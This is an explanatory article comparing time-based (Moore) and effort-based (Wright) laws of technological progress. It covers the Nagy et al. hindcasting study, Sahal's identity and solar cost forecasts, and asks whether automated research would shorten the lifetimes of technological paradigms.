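# Years or effort: what measures how long a technological paradigm lasts

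## Three ways to measure the progress of a technology

Engineers and economists usually measure the progress of a technology by tracking a single number over time, such as the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit or the number of components that fit on a chip. They usually plot it against the calendar year, the quantity of the product made so far, or the research done so far. The choice makes little practical difference while a technology grows steadily. It matters much more when estimating how long a line of technical development will last, because "thirty years" and "thirty thousand researcher-years" give different predictions once the pace of research changes.

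*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) defines a performance curve as a plot of any measure of performance against any measure of experience. The term extends easily to plots of performance against calendar time.

### One aircraft on three axes

The B-17 bomber of the Second World War is a convenient example because Boeing built nearly all of its B-17s in one Seattle factory and the records are good. Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences* gives the direct labour in each airframe, meaning the hours worked by the people who built it. The five aircraft that Boeing delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 hours each. Thirty-five months later, in August 1944, the average was 15,316 hours.

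This is a fall of about 6 per cent a month when plotted against the calendar. Mishina also plots the hours against the number of aircraft delivered so far. A simple regression gives a fall of 27.9 per cent for every doubling of that number, though Mishina regards the estimate as biased even though the fit looks good. A third plot would show the hours against the total time that Boeing's engineers had spent up to each month on the design, the tooling and the methods of assembly. This would require a record of engineering time, which is harder to get than a count of aircraft. Some writers therefore use the count instead. Their reasoning, as Mishina reports it, is that engineers learn something about what to improve from every aircraft built.

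The number of aircraft built so far is a running total, which economists call "experience". The number built each year is a flow. Unlike a flow, a running total cannot fall. Research effort can be measured in the same two ways. A thousand researchers working this year are a flow of research effort, and if they stay for ten years, their cumulative effort is 10,000 researcher-years.

The end of the B-17 programme shows that the distinction matters. Boeing delivered 362 of the aircraft in March 1944 but only 100 in December, when it was converting the plant to a newer bomber, and labour per airframe had climbed back to 21,357 hours. A curve that only falls with time or with the running total cannot explain this rise, because both had kept increasing while the flow dropped. Adam Smith's pin factory, where ten workers with divided tasks made 48,000 pins a day, is the classic example of a saving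 that comes from the flow, and Mishina notes that Wright's reasons for the falling cost of aircraft match Smith's almost point for point.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

The time-based description is named after Gordon Moore, who in 1965 directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) considered the number of components per circuit at which the cost per component was lowest. That number was about 50 and had been growing by "roughly a factor of two per year". Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the prediction, he had extrapolated from five data points, and in 1975 he revised the expected pace to a doubling every two years.

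Later writers dropped the chips and kept the shape. Generalised Moore's law holds that the unit cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year:

cost = B·e^(−mt)

Here B is the cost at the start, t the number of years since then, e the constant 2.718…, and m a rate that differs from one technology to another. If a device costs $100 today and gets 10 per cent cheaper each year, m is about 0.105. The device will cost $90 after one year, $81 after two and about $35 after ten, and its cost will halve about every six and a half years. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) cites rates of performance improvement from 3.1 to 65 per cent a year, so one technology may need more than twenty years to double its performance and another well under two.

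Taken literally, the formula means that progress is inexorable and depends on time, not on anything people control, such as research spending, according to *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013). Moore's own paper does not fully support this reading. He wrote that raising the share of working devices to 100 per cent required no fundamental research and that "Only the engineering effort is needed." The Computer History Museum adds that the prediction became self-fulfilling because the industry's technologists took it as a yearly target. A time-based description may therefore fit the record very well even if the passage of time causes none of the progress, provided that people supply the effort needed to keep to the schedule.

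The effort-based description is older. Theodore Paul Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published a paper in 1936 on how the cost of aeroplanes depends on the quantity produced. His curves became straight lines when he put both axes on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. (He may not have been the first to notice. Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, mentions a report that an air base commander in Ohio had seen the pattern in 1925.) Wright's law in its general form holds that unit cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production:

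cost = B·x^(−w)

In this formula x is the number of units made so far, B is the cost of the first unit, and w sets the speed of improvement. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If the cost falls by 20 per cent per doubling, this factor is 0.8 and w is about 0.32. McNerney and colleagues give 0.8 as a typical reported value. In Hirschmann's account of aircraft assembly, the fourth plane likewise needs 80 per cent of the labour of the second. Our World in Data's *Solar panel prices have fallen by around 20%* gives about the same rate for solar panels with each doubling of installed capacity.

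Suppose the hundredth unit of a product costs $100, and each doubling of cumulative output cuts the unit cost by 20%. The 200th unit will cost $80, the 400th $64, the 800th about $51 and the 1,600th about $41. Each doubling takes twice as many units as the one before, so going from $100 to $80 takes 100 more units, while going from $51 to $41 takes 800. If a factory makes the same number of units every year, its unit cost will therefore fall more and more slowly. To keep the cost falling at a steady yearly rate, the factory has to keep expanding its output.

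Wright's original finding was narrower than the law that bears his name. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer describe it as concerning one model of aeroplane in one plant, and according to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), he looked only at better ways of manufacturing a fixed design, not at improvements from new designs. Ahern and Ritschel (2025) state his relation for the average cost of all units made so far, whereas the general formula above uses the cost of the latest unit. Over a long production run, both give the same exponent w. Wright's data could not justify extending the law from one design in one factory to the whole history of solar panels or computer chips. The case for that extension depends on how well the formula fits later and broader records.

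Nagy and colleagues interpret cumulative production as a proxy for effort, because people learn more as they make more. If effort is what matters, one could replace x with cumulative research effort and keep the rest of the formula.

McNerney and colleagues offer a model of why a curve of this shape might arise. In its simplest version, a technology has one component, with a cost between 0 and 1. Each attempt at innovation draws a new cost at random from that range, and the engineers adopt the new version only if it is cheaper. The chance of success therefore equals the current cost, so half of all attempts succeed when the cost is 0.5, but only one in a hundred when it is 0.01. Each success still halves the cost on average, but successes become rarer as the cost falls. After t attempts the expected cost is 1/(1 + t), which for large t is Wright's law with w equal to 1. In the fuller version,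 changing one component also alters the cost of others that depend on it, and the more such dependencies a design has, the more slowly it improves. The model is highly simplified, since real engineers do not search blindly, but it illustrates an effort-based law, in which cost depends on the number of attempts rather than the number of years. Twice as many attempts per year would bring the technology to the same cost in half the time.

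### Paradigms and how they end

In both laws, the cost keeps falling towards zero as long as t or x increases, so neither can be used alone to predict when a technical approach will reach its limit. That requires a concept of an approach with a beginning and an end.

The economist Giovanni Dosi introduced the idea of a technological paradigm in 1982. He borrowed the word "paradigm" from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who used it for the shared framework that researchers in a field use to decide which problems to work on and what a solution should look like. Dosi and Nelson (2009), in *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes*, describe a technological paradigm as a body of practice, often including a common idea of the product's design, together with an understanding that professionals in the field largely share. In short, it is a shared technical approach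 to a problem, which people improve step by step until the returns fall away or another approach replaces it. The internal combustion engine and the semiconductor are examples.

Electronics before the semiconductor relied on thermionic valves, glass tubes in which a heated element gives off electrons. Engineers tried to reduce the valves' heat loss, improve their vacuum and make them smaller and more reliable. When solid-state components arrived, heat loss mattered less and miniaturisation far more, so the change of paradigm also changed how engineers judged improvement. A trend may still continue unbroken through such a change. Dosi and Nelson trace one in steelmaking from the crucible to the Bessemer process to basic oxygen. A smooth curve for the cost of steel over a century would therefore be little guide to how long any one of those processes lasted. Similarly, Moore's law could hold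 for a product while the paradigms behind it changed.

Within one paradigm, forecasters often expect an S-curve: performance improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears a limit. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extrapolating trends, lists it alongside the exponential curve and the experience curve. A common version is the logistic,

performance = L / (1 + a·e^(−bt))

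where L is the upper limit, a fixes when the rise comes and b how steep it is. Performance never quite reaches L, so anyone who wants to date the end has to pick a threshold, such as 90 per cent of the limit. The variable t is normally the year. One can replace it with cumulative research effort, as the consultant Richard Foster urged in the 1980s, and the same S then describes a paradigm that flattens after a certain amount of work, whenever that work happens to get done.

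A paradigm can end by exhaustion or by displacement. It is exhausted when further effort yields little improvement, which is the flat top of the S-curve. It is displaced when a rival overtakes it while it is still improving, so the timing depends on the effort put into both. A paradigm's lifetime runs from its first sustained improvement until it is exhausted or displaced, whichever comes first.

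### The argument that automated research would shorten paradigms

These definitions make it possible to state an argument about what happens when AI systems take over some or all of the work of researchers:

1. A paradigm reaches exhaustion after a certain amount of cumulative research effort, not after a certain number of years.
2. Automated research multiplies the research effort that goes into a paradigm each year.
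3. The more effort goes in each year, the less time it takes to accumulate a given amount.
4. Therefore, if research is automated, paradigms will last fewer years.

The third premise is simple arithmetic if total progress doesn't depend on how many people work at once. If a paradigm's lifetime effort, meaning the effort it absorbs before it is exhausted, is 40,000 researcher-years, a thousand researchers will get through it in forty years and four thousand in ten. If a thousand researchers start and automation quadruples the effort in year twenty, the remaining half of the work takes five more years, and the paradigm lasts twenty-five. But four thousand people working for one year may not achieve as much as one thousand working for four, since some will duplicate each other's work and some experiments cannot start until others have finished. The second premise, about what AI systems can contribute,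 needs separate evidence.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise, which applies the effort-based description to the end of a paradigm. If the time-based description were correct instead, the paradigm in the example would last forty years whether one thousand or four thousand people worked on it. It is hard to tell from the historical record which description is correct, because Nagy and colleagues found that the two laws forecast costs almost equally well across 62 technologies.

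The time-based and effort-based descriptions make different predictions when effort departs from its usual growth. If a technology's cost has fallen by 20 per cent a year while the cumulative effort behind it doubled every year, both descriptions fit that history perfectly. If cumulative effort then quadruples in a single year, the time-based description still predicts a 20 per cent fall in cost, but the effort-based description predicts 36 per cent. If the next doubling instead takes two years, the time-based description still predicts a fall of 20 per cent a year, while the effort-based description predicts about 11 per cent a year.

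## How Nagy and colleagues compared the laws

In 2013, Nagy and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute and MIT compared Moore's law, Wright's law and four alternatives using the same forecasting test. Until then, supporters of either law could point to technologies that fitted it. Nagy and colleagues describe their study as the first statistically rigorous comparison of these proposals, and later work on the question mostly builds on it.

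### Six accounts of what lowers cost

In all six laws, the logarithm of a technology's unit cost is a linear function of one or two other quantities. In the table, y is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, t is the year, q is the number of units the industry makes that year, and x is cumulative production including that year. The constants a, b and c come from fitting each law to each technology's record. The study adds a noise term to each formula.

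| Law | Formula | What drives the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Moore | log y = b + a·t | The passage of time |
| Wright | log y = b + a·log x | All production so far |
| Lagged Wright | log y = b + a·log(x − q) | All production up to the end of the previous year |
| Goddard | log y = b + a·log q | The scale of this year's production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | log y = b + a·log q + c·log(x − q) | This year's scale and all earlier production |
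| Nordhaus | log y = b + a·t + c·log x | The passage of time and all production so far |

The formulas for Moore and Wright are the logarithmic forms of those in the previous section, with a equal to −m for Moore and −w for Wright.

Goddard proposed his law in 1982 in *Debunking the Learning Curve*. He argued that only economies of scale lower costs, and that experience from past production has no effect. The laws make different predictions when demand collapses. Suppose an industry has made 1,000 units, 100 of them this year, and makes only 50 next year. With an exponent of 0.32, Wright's law predicts that the cost will fall by about 1.5 per cent, because cumulative production has risen by 5 per cent. Goddard's law with the same exponent predicts that the cost will rise by 25 per cent, because annual production has halved. Moore's law predicts the same percentage fall as in any other year.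 When Boeing wound down production of the B-17, the labour needed for each plane rose, which is the direction Goddard's law predicts.

The last two laws in the table are mixtures. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen studied cost reduction at a large producer of speciality chemicals, and their formula combines Goddard's scale effect with Wright's experience effect. The formula named after the economist William Nordhaus combines time with experience. In principle, it could separate their effects, since a large a and a small c would mean that time explains most of the progress.

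### The Performance Curve Database

To test the laws, Nagy and colleagues assembled the Performance Curve Database and made it available online. It contains 62 series, grouped into chemicals, hardware, energy and other. Many are for chemicals and other bulk products, such as aluminium, magnesium, sodium, beer and refined cane sugar, but the database also covers transistors, memory chips and solar panels. Each series is annual and covers between 10 and 39 years.

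Nagy and colleagues used every series they could get that met two conditions, because they needed a large collection to reach statistically significant results. Each series had to give both the price or cost per unit and the amount produced for at least ten consecutive years. The product also had to keep the same functional unit throughout, so that one unit, such as a kilogram of a metal, always counted as the same thing. The researchers say that the series almost certainly contain significant measurement errors, and they hope that pooling many independent series makes the errors random overall.

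Pooling does less to correct the bias that arises because some technologies are more likely than others to have records. According to Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time*, the database draws on personal communications and ten earlier publications, one of which compiles learning rates for energy technologies. People tend to collect long records of cost and output for products that sold for a long time, and researchers who study learning have an extra reason to collect records of products that became cheaper. Products that failed within a few years could not meet the ten-year condition. The 62 technologies are therefore probably a sample of successes.

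### Forecasting years that had already happened

A law can fit past data well and still forecast badly, especially if it has many adjustable constants. Nagy and colleagues therefore used hindcasting: they fitted each law to the early part of a record, then used it to forecast a later part that was already known.

For a given technology and law, Nagy and colleagues chose a year to forecast from and fitted the law to the data from before that year by ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a straight line. They extended the line to a later year and compared the forecast cost with the recorded one. The error is the logarithm of the actual cost minus the logarithm of the forecast cost. If a forecast made in 1980 gives a cost of $40 for 1985 and the actual cost is $50, the error in base 10 is log(50/40), or about 0.10. A forecast of $4,000 against an actual cost of $5,000 has the same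 error, so errors for cheap and expensive products can be compared fairly.

They repeated this for every possible pair of starting year and target year in all 62 series. By the final comparison they had dropped Nordhaus's law, and the remaining five produced 37,745 errors, or about 7,500 per law.

These errors are far from independent. Forecasts for 1990 made in 1980 and in 1981 rest on almost the same data, and if something unusual happened to the cost in 1990, both will be wrong in the same direction. Errors also grow with the horizon, the number of years between the forecast and its target, and some technologies are much harder to forecast than others. A simple average of the errors for each law would ignore all this, so the researchers built a statistical model of the errors themselves:

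√|error| = (a_law + a_tech) + (b_law + b_tech) × horizon + noise

The intercept, a, is the error present even at very short horizons, and the slope, b, is how much the error grows with each further year. Each has a part specific to the law and a part specific to the technology. Nagy and colleagues chose the square root because, of the family of transformations they searched, it made the growth of the error closest to a straight line.

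This is a mixed-effects model. It estimates a separate intercept and slope for each of the five laws, but it assumes that the 62 technologies' deviations from the average come from one bell-shaped distribution and estimates only the shape of that distribution. The model needs 16 numbers, whereas a separate intercept and slope for every combination of law and technology would have needed 620. It also allows the noise to grow with the size of the error, and it allows errors from neighbouring years to resemble each other, so that the 37,745 overlapping errors aren't treated as independent evidence.

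### Wright's narrow lead

Wright's law produced the best forecasts, and Moore's law was close behind. In their July 2012 preprint, Nagy and colleagues called the two "nearly tied". Across all five laws, the intercepts ranged from 0.16 to 0.19 and the slopes from 0.024 to 0.028.

The paper's headline figure, that the root error grows by about 2.5 per cent a year, comes from the slopes. It means that the square root of the logarithmic error rises by about 0.025 each year, which is a fixed increment rather than a growth rate. With an intercept of 0.17, a typical forecast is wrong by about 9 per cent after one year, by a factor of 1.5 after ten years and by a factor of 2.8 after twenty. The choice of law changes these figures only modestly. At ten years, a law with the lowest intercept and slope in the range would be wrong by a factor of about 1.4, and a law with the highest of both by about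 1.7.

Some of the differences are nevertheless statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Goddard's law had a higher intercept than any of the others, so it was worse at short horizons. Nagy and colleagues conclude that cumulative production contains information that annual production lacks, and that people therefore learn from experience. But Goddard's law was not much worse, which suggests to them that scale matters too. They add that annual production rarely fell much in their data, and that such falls would have tested Goddard's law better.

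Errors from the formula of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen grew significantly faster with the forecast horizon than errors from Wright's, lagged Wright's or Goddard's law. The researchers attribute this to the formula's additional constant. A law with more constants can fit the chance variations in a short record more closely, and it then projects those variations into the future.

Nordhaus's law suffered from the same problem so badly that the researchers removed it before the final comparison. It fitted the early data well but then made large and inconsistent errors. When cumulative production grows steadily, its logarithm rises almost in step with the calendar, so the regression can assign a huge effect to one and cancel it with an opposite effect from the other. The sum fits the past, but a small change in the growth of production is enough to ruin the forecast. This failure matters to the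 question of years or effort because Nordhaus's formula is the only one of the six that includes both time and cumulative production. Short records of steady growth are not enough to separate the two effects, so the formula's poor forecasts do not show that only one of them matters.

The comparison between Moore and Wright is less decisive than either of these. On the slope, which shows how fast errors grow, Moore's law was at the boundary of rejection in favour of Wright's. This borderline result is weak evidence because the five laws make ten pairs, each compared on intercept and slope. About one of these twenty comparisons would be significant at the 5 per cent level by chance even if all the laws were equally good. Nagy and colleagues suspect that Moore's law would perform even worse relative to Wright's over longer periods, partly because earlier work had found that information technologies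 improved faster than exponentially over long spans. They explain the closeness of the two laws by Sahal's identity, which makes them equivalent when cost falls exponentially and production grows exponentially.

The technologies differed from each other roughly ten times as much as the laws did, as the researchers also observe. The technologies' intercepts varied over a range of about 0.27, compared with 0.03 for the laws, and their slopes over a range of about 0.033, compared with 0.004. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast. A technology's own record is therefore a better guide to how far to trust a forecast than the choice between Moore's law and Wright's law.

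### Wright's law needs a forecast of production

The hindcasts gave Wright's law an advantage it would not have in a real forecast. Wright's law predicts cost from cumulative production, whereas Moore's law needs only the year. Production up to the target year was already on record, so the researchers could put the true figure into the formula. Someone forecasting the cost in 2050 has to forecast production first, and any error in that forecast carries over into the cost estimate.

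The hindcasts are still a fair test of how well the laws describe past costs, since testing whether cost follows production requires using the actual production figures. But production also responds to cost, because people buy more of a product when it becomes cheaper. Knowing a future year's production may therefore help predict that year's cost even if production does nothing to lower it. Wright's small lead could partly reflect this.

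The production forecast for solar power can be very uncertain. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) forecast that solar panels will generate between 18 and 290 petawatt-hours a year by 2050 (90 per cent prediction interval), with a median of about 85. A petawatt-hour is a trillion kilowatt-hours. The upper end of the interval is 16 times the lower end, or four doublings. If cumulative installations vary in the same proportion and the cost falls by 20 per cent per doubling, the cost at the upper end would be about 60 per cent below the cost at the lower end, before counting any error in Wright's law itself.

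Another forecast for 2050 shows how much the choice between the laws matters once growth slows. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) use Moore's law to forecast a median cost of solar electricity of about $8 per megawatt-hour. Wright's law would give the same figure if installations kept growing at their present rate, but solar and wind would then supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so growth has to slow before then. With more plausible scenarios for installations, Wright's law gives $12 to $15, which is 50 to nearly 90 per cent higher. The researchers regard this gap as small compared with the uncertainty of the forecasts.

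### The solar forecast for 2020

To demonstrate the method, Nagy and colleagues also fitted Moore's law to solar power data from 1977 to 2009 and forecast the cost of electricity from residential systems. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. Neither figure includes storage. For comparison, they gave the wholesale cost of electricity from coal as roughly 5 cents.

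Solar costs had recently risen because materials had become more expensive, so the last observations lay above the long-run trend. The forecast still started on the trend line, so it dropped sharply in its first year. The researchers mention starting instead from the latest observed cost and subtracting the usual yearly fall. They didn't do this, partly because proponents of the laws had not traditionally presented them that way and partly because starting on the trend line gave more stable errors. Starting from the last observation would have given a higher forecast for 2020. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, later developed this alternative for Moore's law and tested it on 53 technologies.

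Checking the forecast directly would require the cost of residential solar power in 2020, in the same dollars and under similar assumptions about sunshine and interest rates. Baumgärtner and Farmer provide a fairly close substitute. In their data for 2022, the mean cost of solar electricity across countries was $97 per megawatt-hour, or 9.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, in 2020 dollars. This is 1.6 times the central forecast for 2020 but within the forecast range.

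However, each country's figure in that mean is itself an average weighted by capacity, so large solar plants count for more than household rooftop systems. Nagy and colleagues put the cost of electricity from industrial-scale systems at about two-thirds of the residential cost, so their forecast implies about 4 cents for large plants, with a range of 2 to 8. The actual figure of 9.7 cents is 2.4 times that forecast and outside the range, even though it is for two years after the forecast's target year.

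Other differences make the forecast look less accurate than it was. The mean gives every country the same weight, so small markets with weak sunshine or expensive loans count as much as the largest markets. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and higher rates raise the cost of anything paid for mostly up front. Adjusting the forecast for inflation to 2020 dollars would raise it somewhat. On balance, the forecast was probably too low, but these figures cannot show by how much.

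The range also shows only the expected size of the error. It is not a confidence interval, and errors larger than expected are common. Even a perfect forecast could not have decided between the two laws, because the researchers made no matching forecast from Wright's law. That forecast would have needed an estimate of how many solar panels the world would install by 2020.

### Later comparisons

Later work has mostly replaced the fitted trend lines with models in which each year's cost starts from the previous year's. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) brings together a decade of this research at the Institute for New Economic Thinking in Oxford. This research has not widened the gap between the laws, and *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) again puts Wright's law only slightly ahead.

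Baumgärtner and Farmer compared the laws using new data on a narrower subject, the cost of a solar installation excluding the panels. This cost includes other equipment, labour and permits, and it varies by country. They fitted several models to five-year windows of national data and forecast the costs in later years. One model used Wright's law with the world's cumulative installations, another used it with each country's own installations, and a third used Moore's law. They found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between these three. Only a version that gave every country its own learning rate did visibly worse, probably because five years of data is too little to estimate so many rates.

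The test had little power to find a difference because costs in different countries move together so closely that the 42 national series contained only about as much information as five independent ones. Baumgärtner and Farmer chose Wright's law with worldwide installations for these costs, largely because national costs have drawn closer together, whereas they would drift apart if each country's costs developed independently. This is equally a problem for Moore's law and Wright's law when either is applied country by country. It supports the view that countries learn from each other, but doesn't show whether that learning depends on time or on the number of units produced. Baumgärtner and Farmer conclude that the best method of forecasting "remains an open question".

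### What the database leaves out

For the question of how long paradigms last, the most serious gap in the 2013 study is its lack of data on research. Wright's law does not distinguish between two products with the same output, even if one has ten times as many researchers working on it. The study can therefore show whether cost followed output slightly better than the calendar, but not what would happen if research multiplied while output stayed the same.

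Requiring a constant functional unit causes a different problem. Nagy and colleagues point out that a transistor in a modern integrated circuit may perform quite differently from a separate transistor of earlier decades, but the database counts each as one unit. If transistors became faster but cost the same, the database would show no progress. When a new approach changes what people want from a product, as solid-state components did after thermionic valves, the old unit may stop making sense, and the record then has to end or start again.

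The database also does not mark where one approach replaced another, so a single series may span several paradigms, as the steelmaking trend does. Since none of the six laws includes a limit, the test could compare how well they forecast costs but could not show whether a paradigm runs out after a number of years or an amount of effort. No series covers more than 39 years, so the data would often include only part of a long-lived paradigm.

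Nagy and colleagues also write that to tell Moore's law from Wright's law, they would need more examples in which production did not increase exponentially than their database contains.

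## Why steady growth makes the two laws look alike

The near-tie in the 2013 hindcasts follows from Sahal's identity, which Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. When production grows steadily and cost falls steadily, the record fits Moore's law and Wright's law equally well, whatever made the product cheaper.

### Sahal's identity

The derivation starts from Moore's law:

cost = B·e^(−mt)

Suppose that cumulative production x also grows exponentially, from a starting amount A and at a rate g:

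x = A·e^(gt)

Dividing both sides by A and taking natural logarithms gives the time in terms of production:

t = (1/g)·log(x/A)

This expression can replace t in the first formula:

cost = B·e^(−(m/g)·log(x/A)) = B·(x/A)^(−m/g)

Time no longer appears in the equation, which is now Wright's law with exponent w = m/g. Conversely, if Wright's law is true and cumulative production grows at the rate g, the cost falls at the constant yearly rate m = w·g, which is Moore's law. The algebra therefore gives no reason to treat either law as more fundamental.

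*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* lists these rates for 51 technologies. For solar panels, based on 41 years of data, m is 0.121 and g is 0.318, so cumulative production grew by about 37 per cent a year. The ratio m/g is 0.38. The researchers also estimated the exponent directly from the yearly changes in cost and cumulative production, and again got 0.38.

The exponent is a ratio, so it can be large because production grew slowly, even if the industry did not learn unusually fast. Sodium and carbon black both became cheaper by about 1.3 per cent a year. Cumulative production of carbon black grew by nearly 5 per cent a year, and its fitted exponent implies a cost reduction of 17 per cent per doubling. Cumulative production of sodium grew by little more than 1 per cent a year, and its exponent implies a reduction of 56 per cent. The sodium figure is so high because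 production growing at that rate takes nearly sixty years to double, and small annual reductions add up over that time.

### Where the identity fails

For wind turbines, m is 0.038 and g is 0.357, so the identity gives an exponent of 0.11, but the fitted exponent is only 0.07. They differ because the fit gives much more weight to years of rapid growth than to years of slow growth. The researchers multiply each year's fall in log cost by that year's growth in log cumulative production, add up the products, and divide by the sum of the squared growth rates.

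Two years of data are enough to show the effect. Suppose that log cumulative production grows by 0.1 in one year and 0.6 in the next, while log cost falls by 0.04 in both. The average fall divided by the average growth is 0.04/0.35, or 0.11. The fitted exponent is (0.1 × 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.04)/(0.01 + 0.36), or 0.08. It is lower because the second year has the most weight in the fit, and in that year log cost fell no more than in the first, although log cumulative production grew six times as much.

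When growth is uneven, the two methods give different exponents only if costs fail to follow that growth. If the cost had fallen six times as much in the second year as in the first, as Wright's law requires, both methods would have given the same exponent. Technologies with erratic growth are therefore the most informative in the data. The table lists the five whose cumulative production grew most erratically, with solar panels for comparison. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the yearly growth rate. The last two columns give the size of the yearly cost changes that each law leaves unexplained, so a smaller number means a better fit.

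| Technology | Growth of cumulative production (g) | Spread of that growth | m/g | Fitted exponent | Unexplained by Moore | Unexplained by Wright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 0.318 | 0.133 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.153 | 0.145 |
| Titanium sponge | 0.241 | 0.196 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.099 | 0.075 |
| Primary magnesium | 0.158 | 0.211 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.089 | 0.088 |
| Polystyrene | 0.214 | 0.149 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
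| Wind turbines | 0.357 | 0.337 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.047 | 0.050 |
| Laser diodes | 0.824 | 0.633 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.202 | 0.227 |

The few technologies that can distinguish the two laws give conflicting results. Titanium sponge, a raw form of the metal, clearly fits Wright's law better. Laser diodes and polystyrene fit Moore's law better, as do wind turbines by a slight margin, and magnesium fits both equally well. The laser diode record covers only 12 years and the titanium record 18, so chance could account for much of the difference.

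### Why cumulative production is so smooth

Industry booms and slumps help distinguish the two laws for fewer of the 51 technologies than one might expect, because Wright's law depends on the running total of production, which they hardly change.

If yearly output has grown at a steady rate g for a long time, the total so far is roughly one year's output divided by g. Output of primary aluminium, the metal smelted from ore, grew by about 9 per cent a year, so a year's output was about a tenth of the total. Suppose smelters have made 1,000 tonnes so far and would normally make 90 this year, but a boom raises this by 30 per cent, to 117. The total then grows by 11.7 per cent instead of 9. With aluminium's fitted exponent of 0.21, Wright's law predicts that the cost will fall by 2.3 per cent instead of 1.8. The boom changes the predicted fall by only half a percentage point, while aluminium's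 cost typically strayed from its trend by 8 per cent in a single year, so 39 years of data are far too few to detect the effect.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* gives a general rule for this smoothing. If the growth rate of output varies randomly around an average of g, then over the long run

variance of growth in cumulative production ≈ variance of growth in output × tanh(g/2)

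The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is always below 1 here and almost equals its input when the input is small. For aluminium it is about 0.044, so the running total should have only 4.4 per cent of the variance of output. The recorded standard deviations are 0.256 for output and 0.040 for the total, so the actual share is 2.4 per cent. The rule is only approximate. For solar panels it implies a standard deviation of about 0.08 in the growth of the total, but the recorded one is 0.13. It still usefully shows that smoothing is weaker in fast-growing technologies, because each year's output makes up more of the total.

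Some of the smoothness in the data comes from an assumption. Records seldom begin with the first unit ever made, so the researchers had to estimate earlier production. They assumed that output had always grown at its average recorded rate and divided the first year's output by that rate. For solar panels the estimate is tiny, less than a megawatt. For sodium it equals more than 75 years of output at the initial level, while the record covers only 16 years. Sodium's cumulative production would therefore have grown smoothly almost regardless of how annual production changed in those 16 years. The researchers describe this estimation method as largely untested.

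### The forecast errors coincide too

Sahal's identity applies to exact curves, but real costs are noisy. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* extends the result to noisy data by working out how large each law's errors should be.

Both forecasts start from the latest known cost. The Moore forecast then subtracts the average past yearly fall in log cost for each year ahead. The Wright forecast subtracts w times the growth in log cumulative production, and the researchers supply the true future production. Let n be the number of yearly changes used to fit the law, h the number of years ahead, and s the size of a typical yearly shock to log cost. If the shocks are independent, the expected squared errors are:

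Moore: s²·(h + h²/n)

Wright: s²·(h + F²/P)

F is the total growth in log cumulative production over the forecast period, and P is the sum of the squared yearly growth rates in the fitting period. In both formulas, the h term represents future shocks. The other term represents the error in estimating m or w from a short record, which matters more the further ahead one forecasts.

If cumulative production grows at the same rate g in every year, past and future, then F is h·g and P is n·g², so g cancels in F²/P and leaves h²/n. The shocks are also the same size under both laws, because both predict the same fall every year. With five yearly changes to fit and a forecast ten years ahead, the bracket is 10 + 20 = 30 for either law. In the actual hindcasts, which also used five yearly changes, the two laws usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount.

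The formulas also show when the two laws should differ. Erratic past growth increases P and makes w easier to estimate, so if Wright's law is true, it should forecast best for industries with an uneven history. Its forecasts are least precise when production accelerates, which is when people most need them. If growth doubles after a steady past, F doubles and the second term quadruples. The bracket in the example then rises from 30 to 90, and the typical error becomes 1.7 times as large.

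Unlike the comparisons that ended in a near-tie, a test Alberth published in 2008 found the experience curve vastly better than a time trend. His method differed from that of the later hindcasts in several ways. For example, he forecast a given number of doublings ahead instead of a given number of years.

### If solar production grew twice as fast

If solar keeps growing at its historical rate, the choice of law has almost no effect on the forecast. Moore's law gives a yearly rate of decline of 0.1213, and Wright's law gives 0.1209.

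Suppose instead that the growth rate of cumulative production doubled, from 0.318 to 0.636, so that the total increased by 89 per cent a year. Moore's law would still predict that the cost falls by 11 per cent a year, because its prediction depends only on time. Wright's law would predict that the cost falls at a rate of 0.38 × 0.636, or about 0.24, which is about 21 per cent a year. After five years, a panel that costs $100 today would cost $55 under Moore's law and $30 under Wright's. Under Moore's law, the cost would take ten years to fall to $30.

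If growth halved instead, Wright's law would predict a fall of about 6 per cent a year, and Moore's law would again predict 11.

A single doubling of output is a much smaller change than a doubled growth rate. If factories doubled their yearly output once and then resumed their old rate of growth, cumulative production would eventually be twice what it would have been otherwise, and under Wright's law the cost would be 23 per cent lower. The industry would have reached that cost about 2.2 years later anyway. Yearly shocks of around 15 per cent make a gain of that size hard to see in the record. A convincing test therefore needs output to depart far from its trend for a long time.

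### Cheaper products sell more

Even a large departure from steady growth may mislead, because production depends partly on cost. The newsletter What's New Under the Sun gives an example in which cost affects production but production has no effect on cost. An industry's costs fall by 20 per cent every two years, however much it makes. Customers buy twice as much after each price cut, so cumulative production also doubles every two years. A plot of cost against cumulative production then shows a perfect learning curve of 20 per cent per doubling, the same rate as in the classic studies of aircraft. Yet a government that paid for extra production would not lower the cost.

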